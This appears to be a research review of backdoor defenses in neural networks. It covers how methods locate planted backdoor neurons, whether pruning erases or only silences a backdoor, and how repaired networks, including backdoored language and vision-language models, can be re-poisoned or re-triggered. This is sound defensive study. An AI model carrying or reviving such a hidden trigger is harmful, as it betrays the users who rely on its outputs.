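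## Can the right neurons be found without the trigger?

*SafeSeek* used the real trigger to find its small sets of neurons, but a defender usually doesn't have the trigger. Researchers can check how well methods choose neurons without it, but researchers don't all define "backdoor neuron" the same way.

### Three ways to define a backdoor neuron

Most literally, backdoor neurons are the ones the attacker changed. This definition helps only if the attacker confined the changes to chosen neurons, because ordinary poisoning can alter weights throughout the network. Some researchers instead rank neurons by trigger-activated change (TAC), their response to the real trigger, or use ablation to find the neurons the attack depends on.

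Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, use ablation. They delete one filter k at a time and measure how much the loss on triggered images rises:

$$\mathrm{BLC}_k=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\ell(f_{-k}(\delta(x)),t)\big]-\mathbb{E}_x\big[\ell(f(\delta(x)),t)\big]$$

Here f₋ₖ is the network without filter k, and t is the attacker's target. A high value means that removing the filter makes the network less certain of the attacker's answer. The same measurement on clean images uses the true labels. In ResNet-18 networks with six different backdoors, deleting some filters raised both losses, so these filters served both the backdoor and normal classification. Even a tiny rise counts, so this result shows that some overlap exists but not how much.

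The definitions can pick out different neurons. Suppose an attacker retrains neuron A to detect the trigger but doesn't change neuron B, which is in the next layer and gets most of its input from A. Both have a high TAC, but only A was planted. If two planted neurons can each carry the attack alone, both have a high TAC, yet deleting only one does little to stop the attack. A component can also respond perfectly to the trigger without controlling anything, as some attention features in Gaperon did.

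### Planting backdoors in known neurons

In *BDefects4NN*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in neurons they chose, so they knew which neurons carried the backdoor. They started from benign networks of four designs (VGG-13, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34), trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or GTSRB. In each layer, they ranked the neurons by their contribution to the output on clean images of the target class. They chose groups from all parts of the ranking to include both important and unimportant neurons. Each group contained one or two neurons per layer, or 5%, 10% or 20% of every layer.

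For three attacks (BadNets, Blend and TrojanNN), they fine-tuned only the chosen neurons and the final classification layer on poisoned data. The fourth attack, subnet replacement, overwrote the chosen neurons. They kept a network only if switching off the chosen neurons lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by more than 50 points. Of 2,640 candidates, 1,654 passed. On average, switching off the chosen neurons lowered ASR by 89 points and clean accuracy by 10.

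The database is unsuitable for testing whether ordinary backdoors are localized, because Xiao and colleagues discarded the networks in which the chosen neurons didn't matter enough. Its labels may also be incomplete, because fine-tuning the final layer can strengthen the link between the target class and any neuron that feeds into that layer, including neurons labeled clean.

### What a score of 17.64% means

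Xiao and colleagues scored six methods with a weighted Jaccard index. Let T be the set of planted neurons, N the set that a method names, and c_k neuron k's share of the planted neurons' total contribution to the backdoor. The score is

$$\mathrm{WJI}=\frac{|T|\,\sum_{k\in T\cap N}c_k}{|T\cup N|}$$

The shares add up to 1, so a perfect list scores 100%. If all planted neurons contribute equally, the score is the ordinary Jaccard index. For example, if ten neurons were planted and a method selects ten, five of them correctly, the two sets together contain 15 different neurons. The score is then 5/15, or 33%, although half of the list is right. In general, if a method selects as many neurons as were planted and a fraction h of them is correct, the score is h/(2 − h).

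The average score on CIFAR-10 was 17.64%. With equal contributions, that corresponds to a list that is about 30% correct. But the average combines very different methods:

| Method | Neurons it names | Average score | One or two planted per layer | 20% of each layer planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLP | High Lipschitz bound | 41.8% | 81.8% | 18.8% |
| ANP | Sensitive to changed weights | 36.1% | 34.3% | 34.2% |
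| SLICER | Low contribution on clean images | 12.5% | 4.6% | 16.7% |
| deepmufl | Suspicious in tests on altered copies | 7.2% | 4.4% | 13.6% |
| Neural Cleanse | Strong response to a reconstructed trigger | 6.0% | 12.2% | 5.3% |
| Fine-Pruning | Low activity on clean images | 2.3% | 0.1% | 2.6% |

Deepmufl is a general tool for finding faults in neural networks. Xiao and colleagues built SLICER to test the idea that faulty neurons are unimportant. In the table, CLP is very good at finding a narrow backdoor but much worse at finding a wide one, while ANP is about equally good at both.

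The scores of SLICER and deepmufl rise with the size of the backdoor, partly because planted neurons are easier to find by chance when there are more of them. If 20% of each layer were planted, a method that picked 20% of each layer at random would find about 20% of the planted neurons. Its score would be 0.2/1.8, or 11%, which is not far below the scores of deepmufl, SLICER and CLP at that size.

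The test was harder for Fine-Pruning and Neural Cleanse than for the other four methods, because they identified neurons only in the layer before the output, while every layer contained planted neurons. For the other four, Xiao and colleagues specified how many neurons to identify in each layer, which no real defender would know. All the methods could use 5% of the clean training data.

Scores on VGG networks were about 2.2 times as high as on ResNets. Xiao and colleagues suggest that ResNet's skip connections, which let signals bypass layers, make planted neurons harder to find. Scores also depended on the attack. When the team planted DFST in 5% of each layer of VGG-13, CLP scored only 3% and ANP 17%.

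They also planted backdoors in a lane detector and in ChatGLM, a language model with 6 billion parameters, but Fine-Pruning was the only method they could apply directly to these models. It scored 4.1% on the lane detector and 0.26% on ChatGLM, where pruning the neurons it identified left the attack success rate at 99.6%. All these scores date from 2024, and the comparison doesn't include RNP.

Later methods may locate neurons more accurately, but some need more information. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much each neuron contributes to the output on a triggered image, in both the backdoored network and a clean one, and looks for the neurons whose contributions differ most. A defender who had a clean version of the network could use it instead of repairing the backdoored one.

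### Repairing the neurons on the list

Xiao and colleagues then repaired the networks, either by pruning the named neurons or by fine-tuning only those neurons on clean data for ten epochs (passes through the data). For comparison, they also repaired the planted neurons, which a perfect method would have named. The table shows average changes on CIFAR-10 in percentage points. A negative loss means accuracy improved.

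| Neurons chosen by | Pruning: fall in ASR | Pruning: accuracy lost | Fine-tuning: fall in ASR | Fine-tuning: accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect localization | 91 | 21 | 93 | −1 |
| CLP | 65 | 29 | 90 | −1 |
| ANP | 85 | 16 | 86 | −1 |
| SLICER | 33 | 14 | 33 | −1 |
| deepmufl | 28 | 30 | 35 | 15 |
| Neural Cleanse | 22 | 1 | 4 | 29 |
| Fine-Pruning | 4 | 2 | 2 | 22 |
| Average of the six methods | 40 | 15 | 41 | 10 |

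Better localization generally led to better repair, but even a perfect list of the planted neurons did not guarantee that pruning would work well. Pruning exactly those neurons barely lowered accuracy when there were one or two per layer, but it lowered accuracy by 13 points when 5% of each layer was planted and by 46 points when 20% was. Many of these neurons had been useful before the attack, and in the three poisoning attacks they stayed connected to the rest of the network. Fine-tuning the same neurons removed the backdoor without this loss of accuracy.

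Surprisingly, pruning ANP's list repaired the network better than pruning the planted neurons when 5% of each layer was planted, though the table's averages partly hide this. ANP scored 39%, so a good part of its list was wrong. Yet pruning that list lowered ASR by 93 points and accuracy by 5, while pruning the planted neurons lowered ASR by only 84 points and accuracy by 13.

### Estimating TAC from clean images

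Iwahana and colleagues avoid guessing from a neuron's general properties. They try to reconstruct TAC itself in the layer before the output. They assume that a trigger changes this layer's activations only as much as it needs to for the network to answer with the target class. For each class k, they therefore look for the smallest shift s that would move every clean image into that class:

$$s_k^*=\arg\min_s\;\tfrac12\|s\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad(w_k-w_j)^\top(\hat x_i+s)\ge0\;\;\text{for all }i\text{ and all }j\ne k$$

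Here x̂_i is the list of activations for clean image i, and w_j contains the final layer's weights for class j. The condition requires class k to score at least as high as every other class. For each rival class, only the image that is hardest to move matters, so CIFAR-10 needs nine conditions, however many images the defender has.

Suppose "dog" leads "airplane" by 6 points on the hardest image. The layer has two neurons, and their weights toward "airplane" exceed their weights toward "dog" by 0.6 and 0.2. The smallest shift that closes the gap is (9, 3), because 0.6 × 9 + 0.2 × 3 = 6. The neuron with the stronger link to "airplane" gets the larger share of the shift.

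The defender doesn't know the target class, so the method computes a shift for every class and looks for an unusually small one. Training on triggered images should move the target class's boundary closer to the clean images, so a smaller shift is enough to cross it. To compare the shifts, Iwahana and colleagues subtract the average length from each shift's length and divide by the standard deviation. In the CIFAR-10 networks, the target class had a value between −2.35 and −2.92, while the lowest value in a clean network was −1.48. The method found the right class for all six attacks on all three datasets.

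To test the reconstruction, they compared the top K% of neurons by true TAC with the top K% in each method's ranking. The overlap is most informative when K is small, since every method would score 100% at K = 100. In a layer of 512 neurons, the top 5% is about 26 neurons, and a random list of 26 would share only one or two of them.

The reconstructed TAC had high overlap at small K on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet. RNP, the steadiest of the older methods, did well on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB but poorly on Tiny ImageNet. So clean images can reveal many of the neurons that respond most to a trigger, at least in one layer and for six attacks with a single target class. Those attacks did not include Narcissus, Adap-Blend or Grond.

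The shift differs slightly from TAC because it is always a combination of differences between the final layer's weights. A neuron with equal weights toward every class has a shift of zero, even if it responds strongly to the trigger. This could make the shift a better guide than TAC to a neuron's influence, although the overlap test would count the difference as an error.

But high overlap did not guarantee a good repair. The table compares the average results of pruning by RNP and by reconstructed TAC across the six attacks, with accuracy losses in percentage points.

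| | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNP: overlap at small K | High | High | Low |
| RNP: ASR left | 62.7% | 14.5% | 11.2% |
| RNP: accuracy lost | 0.2 | 6.6 | 8.4 |
| Reconstructed TAC: overlap at small K | High | High | High |
| Reconstructed TAC: ASR left | 46.0% | 35.0% | 16.8% |
| Reconstructed TAC: accuracy lost | 3.0 | 0.3 | 3.8 |

RNP left the lowest ASR on Tiny ImageNet, the dataset where its overlap was worst. It cut ASR there to below 0.1% for BadNets, TrojanNN and Blend, with a loss of less than 2 points of accuracy each time. Iwahana and colleagues add the shift to clean activations and fine-tune the network to give the correct answer anyway, rather than relying on pruning. This left an average ASR of 2.4% on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB and 0.4% on Tiny ImageNet.

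### How a mostly wrong list can stop an attack

A defender can stop a backdoor without finding every neuron in it. Suppose ten planted neurons each add 1 point to the target class, and the attack needs more than 6 points. Removing any four of them leaves 6 points, so the attack fails. If a method lists ten neurons and only four are planted ones, its overlap with the planted set is just 25% (4 shared neurons out of 16 distinct ones), but pruning its list still works. Pruning the six wrong neurons does little harm to the clean task if the network has others that can do their job.

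Pruning a short list of neurons can also stop an attack if the backdoor depends on each of them. If a backdoor passes through one neuron in each of ten layers, a method that finds only the last one scores 10% but still stops the attack. Similarly, in the VGG-13 networks with one or two planted neurons per layer, Neural Cleanse scored 21%, but pruning the neurons it identified lowered ASR by 85 points and accuracy by less than 1. This may also explain RNP's results on Tiny ImageNet, because RNP prunes filters throughout the network, while the overlap test covered only the layer before the output.

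Pruning sometimes stops the attack only because it ruins the whole network. In the ResNet-34 networks with a backdoor planted in 20% of each layer, pruning the neurons deepmufl picked lowered ASR by 59 points, but it also lowered clean accuracy from 70% to about 13%, close to random guessing among ten classes. A ruined network can also keep much of its ASR. Across networks of all four designs with backdoors of this size, pruning the neurons CLP picked left accuracy at about 12% but lowered ASR by only 27 points. A network that labels nearly everything "airplane" still has a high ASR if "airplane" is the target.

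Accuracy fell by only 5 points at the 5% level, so general damage can't explain ANP's results there. The "wrong" neurons at that level may include some that carry the backdoor, such as unplanted neurons that pass on its signal or have a strengthened link to the target class. ANP may also have found planted neurons that mattered for the backdoor and spared those that mattered for clean images.

Fine-tuning is even more tolerant of errors. When 20% of each layer's neurons were planted, fine-tuning the neurons CLP selected lowered ASR by 83 points and slightly improved accuracy, even though CLP's score was only 19%. SLICER scored 17%, but fine-tuning its neurons lowered ASR by only 47 points, so lists with similar scores can differ greatly in usefulness.

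### Deciding when to stop

Even with a good ranking, a defender who can't measure ASR has to decide how many neurons to prune. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), like *Fine-Pruning*, stops once clean accuracy has fallen by more than a set amount, 5% in the 2026 paper. But clean accuracy doesn't show whether the backdoor neurons have been pruned. Suppose two networks have the same accuracy curve, flat for the first 50 neurons pruned and down 5% after 60. If the backdoor neurons are among the first 20 in one network's ranking and between ranks 70 and 90 in the other's, this stopping rule removes them from the first network and leaves all of them in the second.

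Fixed thresholds don't transfer well either. Iwahana and colleagues pruned with RNP at mask thresholds of 0.7 for CIFAR-10, 0.95 for GTSRB and 0.1 for Tiny ImageNet, and with ANP at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.001. The threshold may explain RNP's poor result on CIFAR-10. RNP ranked the neurons well and the network lost almost no accuracy, but ASR remained at 63%, so pruning probably stopped too early. Pruning by reconstructed TAC used a fixed ratio of 20%, which may also have been wrong for some networks.

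Identifying the target class from the size of the shift also requires a threshold. Iwahana and colleagues flag a class if its standardized value is below −2 on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, but below −3.5 on Tiny ImageNet, where even the clean network had a class at −2.45. The −3.5 threshold could never flag a class on CIFAR-10, because with ten classes no standardized value can be lower than −3.

A defender could reconstruct a trigger and prune neurons until that trigger stops working, but the real trigger might still work. Relying on default settings instead is risky, because they come from tests on known attacks. *SoK* (2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defenses, criticizes the field for relying on very simple datasets and fixed triggers and for rarely testing against attackers who adapt to the defense.

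### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The networks needed for a better test already exist. According to BDefects4NN's *Database Organization* page, each network comes with triggered test data, a list of its planted neurons, and those neurons' contributions to the backdoor. An experimenter could also measure each neuron's TAC and search for the smallest groups of neurons whose removal stops the attack. Each trigger-free method would then rank all the neurons without being given the number to select.

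The most useful step would be to split each method's list into correct and incorrect neurons and prune the two parts separately, with equally many random neurons from the same layers pruned as a control. If pruning only the correct neurons stops the attack, partial localization is enough. If pruning the incorrect ones stops it and pruning random ones doesn't, the labels have missed part of the backdoor. If random pruning works just as well, the method's pruning has only damaged the network. Recording accuracy for each class would show whether ASR fell because the network can no longer recognize the target class.

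To test the threshold, the experimenter would have to fix each method's stopping rule before measuring ASR. The experimenter should then repeat the test on networks with ordinary poisoning and on Grond, using TAC and group ablation in place of a list of planted neurons, which those networks lack. A method that succeeds only on the database may detect only the way Xiao and colleagues plant backdoors, which would not help a defender much against an unknown attacker.

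## Does pruning erase the backdoor or only silence it?

If a defender prunes neurons until the attack success rate (ASR) is near zero, the original trigger rarely produces the attacker's answer, but the network may still detect it. Suppose neurons in the early layers detect a white square, and one neuron in the last layer responds to their signal by adding 5 points to the score for "airplane". Pruning the last-layer neuron silences the backdoor, but the early neurons still respond to every white square, and a small change to the weights could reconnect them to the "airplane" score. The backdoor is erased only if the network processes the trigger as a network without the backdoor would.

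### How fast repaired networks relearn the backdoor

In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tried to reteach repaired networks their old backdoor. They briefly trained each network on a small set of images, mostly clean but including a handful with the trigger and the attacker's label. They used so few triggered images because more would have taught the backdoor even to a benign network.

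They ran the same test on a benign network and on one repaired by fine-tuning on correctly labeled images containing the real trigger. The table shows the average ASR in percent for four attacks (BadNets, Blend, SSBA and the clean-label attack LC) on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, with 5% of the training data poisoned.

| Network | Kind of repair | ASR before relearning | ASR after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
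| Benign | None | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| Repaired with the real trigger | Fine-tuning | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| ANP | Pruning | 1.5 | 83.9 |
| FT-SAM | Fine-tuning | 3.0 | 87.3 |
| BTI-DBF | Fine-tuning with a reconstructed trigger | 1.5 | 92.1 |
| FST | Fine-tuning | 0.7 | 93.9 |
| I-BAU | Fine-tuning | 2.9 | 98.3 |

Before relearning, the repaired networks' ASR was almost as low as the benign network's. After relearning, pruning did slightly better than the four fine-tuning defenses, but its ASR was still about 30 times that of the benign network. ANP had cut the ASR of BadNets to 4%, and relearning raised it back to 100%. On ResNet-50, the average ASR after ANP and relearning was again 84%. On DenseNet-161, ANP failed to stop BadNets even before relearning, and the other three attacks returned to an average ASR of 71%.

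In one case, pruning kept the backdoor from returning where fine-tuning did not. When only 1% of the training data contained the Blend trigger, relearning raised ASR to 0.8% after ANP, compared with 95% after BTI-DBF and almost 100% after FST and I-BAU. So pruning can remove what a backdoor needs to return, but a low ASR before relearning doesn't show whether it has.

The way Min and colleagues set up ANP may have made relearning easier. They tried a range of pruning thresholds and reported the one that best combined low ASR with high clean accuracy. This favors a network pruned just enough to make the trigger fail, which probably keeps more of the backdoor than one pruned further.

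### Why a pruned backdoor can return

Leftover detectors speed up relearning because a training step changes each last-layer weight in proportion to its neuron's activation. Suppose the trigger produces an activation of 10 in a leftover detector and an activation of 1 in the most responsive neuron of a benign network. The detector's weight to the target class then changes 10 times as much, and that change is multiplied by an activation 10 times as large, so the step adds 100 times as much to the target class's score through the detector.

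Even the pruned neurons may not be gone. In ResNet-18, ANP sets a channel's rescaling factor γ to zero but leaves the filter's weights as they were. The channel's output y and the gradient for γ at one position are

$$y=\gamma\hat z+\beta,\qquad \frac{\partial\ell}{\partial\gamma}=\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial y}\,\hat z$$

where ẑ is the filter's normalized output and β is a constant. With γ at zero, the channel no longer passes on the trigger's signal, but ẑ can still be large when the trigger is present. If later training is free to change γ, a few triggered images can turn the old detector back on. Deleting the channel from the network, or keeping γ at zero, would prevent this. Other neurons could still take over its role.

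Two studies of language models suggest how that might happen, though neither concerned backdoors. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied how a model recalls facts and found that when they ablated one attention layer, another compensated. They also found that late MLP layers lower the score of the most likely answer. Suppose two attention layers each add 5 points to an answer's score, and a late MLP layer subtracts 4 points from a total of 10 but only 1 from a total of 5. Ablating one attention layer then lowers the final score by only 2 points, from 6 to 4, although that layer had contributed 5.

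For backdoors, this means that removing a component may weaken the attack by less than the component contributed. But the compensation happens immediately, without training, so an ASR measured after pruning already includes it. The Hydra effect therefore can't by itself explain why a successful repair later fails. But it suggests that networks can compute the same answer in several ways, and later training could strengthen one that pruning left in place.

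Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, pruned neurons that represented particular concepts and then retrained the models. The models quickly regained their performance. Advanced concepts moved to earlier layers, and pruned concepts moved to neurons that already represented something similar. By analogy, if a neuron that detects a backdoor trigger is pruned, another neuron that responds weakly to the trigger, or to patterns like it, could take over.

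The analogy depends on whether recognizing the trigger is useful for fitting the new training data. Retraining presumably brought back the pruned concepts because they were useful for the training task. Recognizing the trigger doesn't help a repaired classifier fit clean images, but it did help in the tests of Min and colleagues because their retraining data included triggered images. Their results show that a repaired network is easy to poison again with the same trigger, but they don't show that the backdoor returns during ordinary use or clean retraining.

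Pruning can also activate a backdoor. *Logit Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (2026) describes conditional backdoors, which stay dormant in the original model and start working once someone prunes or quantizes it (stores its weights with less precision). These attacks exploit pruning meant to make a model smaller, not to remove a backdoor, but a defender who tests a model only before pruning it could still miss them.

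### Changing the trigger instead of the network

An attacker who cannot retrain the repaired network may still be able to change the trigger. In *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) looked for small changes to the original trigger that would make it work again. They tested six defenses, all of which retrain the network, so their results apply to pruning only by analogy.

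They also measured how much of the backdoor remained inside the repaired networks. They used trigger-activated change (TAC) to find the backdoor neurons in each layer of the original backdoored network. They then compared those neurons' activations on triggered images across networks, using centered kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score that is 1 if two networks arrange the same images in the same way. If S_D is the similarity between the repaired and backdoored networks in a layer, and S_C the similarity between a benign and the backdoored network, the backdoor existence coefficient (BEC) over N layers is

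$$\mathrm{BEC}=\frac1N\sum_{l=1}^{N}\frac{S_D^{(l)}-S_C^{(l)}}{1-S_C^{(l)}}$$

For example, if S_D is 0.8 and S_C is 0.4 in every layer, the BEC is 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. A value of 0 means the repaired network resembles the backdoored one no more than a benign network does, and 1 means those neurons are unchanged.

The BEC stayed well above zero in networks with a very low ASR. It was especially high after FST, which resets the final layer. FST is a clear case of silencing because it breaks the link between the detectors and the network's output but leaves most of the detectors' behavior intact. Networks with a higher BEC were usually easier to attack with a modified trigger.

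The BEC would be less reliable for pruned networks because it covers only the neurons that were prominent before the repair. If a defender prunes those neurons, their old activation patterns disappear, leaving no similarity to measure. The BEC could then miss a backdoor that survives in other neurons.

The six defenses reduced the average attack success rate across seven attacks on CIFAR-10 to 17%. Zhu, Liang and Wu found modified triggers that raised it to 94% when they had full access to the repaired network, and to 60% when they could only submit images and read the scores.

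But small, carefully chosen changes to an image can also fool networks that never had a backdoor. On benign networks, the same method produced the target class 85% of the time with full access and 57% with queries only. Most of the apparent revival on CIFAR-10 may therefore be unrelated to the old backdoor. The gap between repaired and benign networks was larger on Tiny ImageNet, where modified triggers with full access worked 71% and 40% of the time, respectively.

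Min and colleagues also revived backdoors without changing the repaired network, and their tests did include ANP. They searched for small image changes that imitate the effect of relearning. These changes raised ASR on triggered images by an average of 66 percentage points across five defenses, but had little effect on clean images or benign networks. The effect on benign networks was small partly because the search penalized changes that also fooled the network repaired with the real trigger, which stood in for a benign one. Without this penalty, the changes fooled benign networks too.

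### Repairs designed to last

Min and colleagues looked for a reason why repair with the real trigger lasts. They mixed the weights of the backdoored network, W₀, with those of a repaired one, W₁:

$$W(t)=(1-t)\,W_0+t\,W_1$$

After ordinary repairs, the backdoor worked again on more than 20% of triggered images once the backdoored network supplied somewhat more than half of the mixture. After repair with the real trigger, ASR stayed near zero until the backdoored network supplied over 80%. Min and colleagues conclude that ordinary repairs leave the network too close to the backdoored one. The mixing test is less informative for pruning, because an equal mixture just restores every pruned neuron at half strength.

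Their remedy, path-aware minimization (PAM), trains the network as if it were closer to its backdoored state than it is. PAM first reconstructs a trigger with BTI-DBF. At each step, it moves the current weights W a distance ρ toward W₀, calculates there how to reduce the error on clean images and on images with the reconstructed trigger, and applies that correction to W:

$$W\leftarrow W-\eta\,\nabla\mathcal L\!\left(W+\rho\,\frac{W_0-W}{\|W_0-W\|_2}\right)$$

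Because the backdoor is stronger at the shifted point, the correction continues after the trigger has stopped working at W itself. In the test with four attacks, ASR after relearning was 4.6%, close to the 2.2% for repair with the real trigger. PAM lowered clean accuracy by about 2 points. A larger ρ gives more lasting protection. Against Blend, raising ρ from 0.1 to 0.9 reduced ASR after relearning from 33% to 0.3% and clean accuracy from 93.6% to 92.5%.

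PAM did less well in a newer test. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, repeated the relearning test on ten attacks with ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10. The table averages their results for the six attacks (BadNets, Blend, WaNet, Reflection, IAD and SSBA) that both pruning methods, ANP and RNP, had reduced to an ASR below 5%. Accuracy losses are in percentage points.

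| Repair | ASR before relearning | ASR after relearning | Clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANP (pruning) | 2% | 35% | 3.3 |
| RNP (pruning) | 3% | 35% | 1.7 |
| SAU (fine-tuning) | 4% | 78% | 5.9 |
| BTI-DBF (fine-tuning) | 20% | 67% | 4.3 |
| PAM (fine-tuning) | 7% | 32% | 8.2 |
| BI-BAU (fine-tuning) | 2% | 8% | 4.8 |
| Fine-tuning with the real trigger | 1% | 16% | 2.5 |

On average, pruned networks relearned the backdoor much less readily than those repaired with SAU or BTI-DBF, but slightly more readily than those repaired with PAM. The results varied widely between attacks. After RNP, BadNets returned to only 2%, while SSBA rose from 0.4% to 93%. After ANP, Reflection returned to 75%, but this is weak evidence of a leftover backdoor because Reflection also returned to 71% after repair with the real trigger. Networks may just learn this trigger very quickly.

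The two studies' results differ most for ANP against BadNets. Min and colleagues found that the attack's success rate returned to 100% after relearning, but in the 2026 test it returned to only 3.6%. One possible reason is that ANP pruned more in the 2026 test, since clean accuracy fell by 3.8 points, compared with 0.3 in the older test. But RNP also kept BadNets from returning without any loss of accuracy, and in one of Min and colleagues' ResNet-50 networks, ANP lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points and the LC attack still returned to 81%. Differences in how the two groups trained the networks or ran the relearning test may matter as much.

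Their results for PAM also differ. BadNets returned to 58% after PAM in the 2026 test, compared with 4% in the older one. Zhu, Wei and colleagues argue that PAM depends on BTI-DBF, which reconstructs triggers poorly when clean and backdoor features overlap. That could explain PAM's poor results against attacks such as Adap-Blend, but it is less likely to explain the BadNets result, because a BadNets patch is among the easiest triggers to reconstruct. Another difference is that Min and colleagues used different values of ρ for different attacks, which a defender who doesn't know the attack couldn't do.

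Zhu, Wei and colleagues also propose a repair, BI-BAU. It alters clean images so that their internal features move in the direction associated with the backdoor while their content stays recognizable, then trains the network to classify them correctly. They reason that this training should undo the backdoor's changes to the weights while disturbing the changes needed for clean images as little as possible. After relearning, ASR averaged 12% across all ten attacks, close to the 10% for repair with the real trigger. ASR for the clean-label attack SIG still returned to 34%, and clean accuracy fell by about 6 points on average. BI-BAU's developers ran this comparison themselves, so an independent test would be useful.

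A study of vision-language models, which describe images or answer questions about them, suggests a different remedy. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared the weight changes from poisoned fine-tuning with those from clean fine-tuning. Most of the main directions of change were similar, but a few in the poisoned update were nearly at right angles to every direction in the clean one. Removing those few directions cut ASR to zero.

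They then measured how much of the weight change along those directions, D, survived each defense. With ΔW for the change before the defense and ΔW′ for the change after it, both relative to the pretrained weights, the retained share is

$$r=\frac{\sum_l\|\Delta W'^{(l)}D^{(l)}\|_F^2}{\sum_l\|\Delta W^{(l)}D^{(l)}\|_F^2}$$

r was at least 0.93 for every existing defense tested, including Fine-Pruning, ANP and CLP, even though Fine-Pruning had cut ASR below 1% for two of six attacks in a captioning test. These results suggest that pruning silences the backdoor rather than erasing it, but r is a doubtful measure for pruning. Setting a neuron's weights to zero counts as a change equal to the negative of its pretrained weights, which can add to ΔW′ along D. A high r also doesn't mean that the backdoor works, because a model that kept only these directions had a low ASR.

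Their repair, OrthoPurify, needs the public pretrained weights and a few dozen clean examples. The defender briefly fine-tunes the pretrained weights on those examples to estimate the clean directions, then removes the unusual ones from the suspect model:

$$W_{\text{new}}=W-\Delta W\,D D^{\top}$$

This left at most 17% of the original change along those directions and an attack success rate of zero in all 24 main combinations of model, task and attack. Unlike pruning, the method restores the weights to their pretrained values along the chosen directions and leaves every neuron in place.

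### Whether a defender needs erasure

A defender may only need the known attacker's trigger to fail. If the attacker poisoned a public dataset and has no further access to the network, it matters little that training on a few triggered images could restore the backdoor. An attacker who can add images to later training data could also plant a new backdoor, so what pruning left of the old one matters mainly because it reduces the number of images needed.

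This reply is weaker when other people fine-tune the repaired model on data the defender hasn't checked, or when the attacker can adjust the trigger after the repair. The attacker may not need access to the repaired model to adjust the trigger. Zhu, Liang and Wu developed modified triggers on networks repaired with some defenses and tested them on networks repaired with others. The triggers worked between 70% and nearly 100% of the time on average, depending on the defense. A supply-chain attacker has the original backdoored model, so they can repair copies of it and develop triggers on those.

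The remaining backdoor adds less danger if a benign network is already easy to fool. In the tests where the attacker had full access, modified triggers succeeded more often on repaired networks than on benign ones, by 9 points on CIFAR-10 and 31 points on Tiny ImageNet. Erasing the backdoor would remove only this extra vulnerability, since the attacker could still fool the network as they would a benign one.

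### Measuring erasure

Relearning is the most useful basis for a measurement because it can detect leftovers in any part of the network. Let n be the number of triggered images needed to raise ASR to 50% under a fixed training procedure. An experimenter could compare the repaired network with a benign one from which they have pruned the same share of neurons in each layer:

$$\text{savings}=1-\frac{n_{\text{repaired}}}{n_{\text{benign, pruned}}}$$

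If it takes 40 poisoned images to teach the backdoor to the benign network and 4 to reteach it to the repaired one, the savings are 0.9, and pruning has mostly silenced the backdoor. Savings near zero would be good evidence of erasure. The benign network is pruned too because pruning itself might make a network easier or harder to poison.

The experimenter should also teach both networks an unrelated trigger of the same kind. If the repaired network also learns the new trigger from 4 images, it is easy to poison in general, and its quick relearning of the old trigger is only weak evidence of a leftover backdoor. Running the test once with the pruned channels deleted and once with them free to change would show whether the backdoor returns through its old neurons or through others.

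To find what remains of the backdoor, the experimenter could measure TAC in every surviving channel, not only in the neurons that were prominent before the repair, and compare it with TAC in the benign network. This comparison is essential when the trigger is made of the target class's own features, as in Narcissus, because even a completely repaired network would still respond to it somewhat.

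## What knowing the location would allow a defender to do

A defender who knew which neurons carry a backdoor could delete them, retrain only them, or leave them in place and block any input that activates them strongly. These plans assume that changing the neurons that carry a behavior will stop it. Whether it does depends on how the defender found the neurons.

### From carrying a behavior to removing it

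A defender who found the units by ablation already knows that switching them off stops the attack, so deleting them will stop it too, at least on inputs similar to those tested and until further training restores the backdoor.

Trigger-activated change and activation patching leave a wider gap between locating a backdoor and being able to remove it. A unit that carries the trigger's signal may not be necessary for the attack, or it may also do work the model needs, as with the position in the text that the French trigger's signal passes through in Gaperon.

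Even if an edit to the located units works, a different edit may work better. A defender can interrupt a signal at any layer it passes through, or let it pass and cancel its effect later. Weight orthogonalization stopped most of the backdoors in vision transformers without singling out any neurons. To learn whether location is a good guide to where to edit, a defender has to edit in several places and compare the results.

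### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, made this comparison for facts. They used GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, and 652 facts that it completes correctly. To locate each fact, they used causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They added noise to the subject of a sentence so that the model lost the answer, restored the original MLP outputs in five neighboring layers at one token, and measured how much of the lost probability came back:

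$$\text{tracing effect}=\frac{p_{\text{restored}}-p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{original}}-p_{\text{noised}}}$$

For one sentence about the Space Needle, the model gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 normally and 0.001 with noise. If restoring some layers raised that probability to 0.462, the tracing effect would be 0.5.

They then gave the model a false answer to each fact with ROME, a method that changes one weight matrix in one MLP layer. They tried nine different layers and scored each edit by how far it raised the probability of the false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise:

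$$\text{rewrite score}=\frac{p_{\text{after}}-p_{\text{before}}}{1-p_{\text{before}}}$$

If facts are easiest to change where the model stores them, the tracing effect and the rewrite score should rise together. At layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edit, their correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

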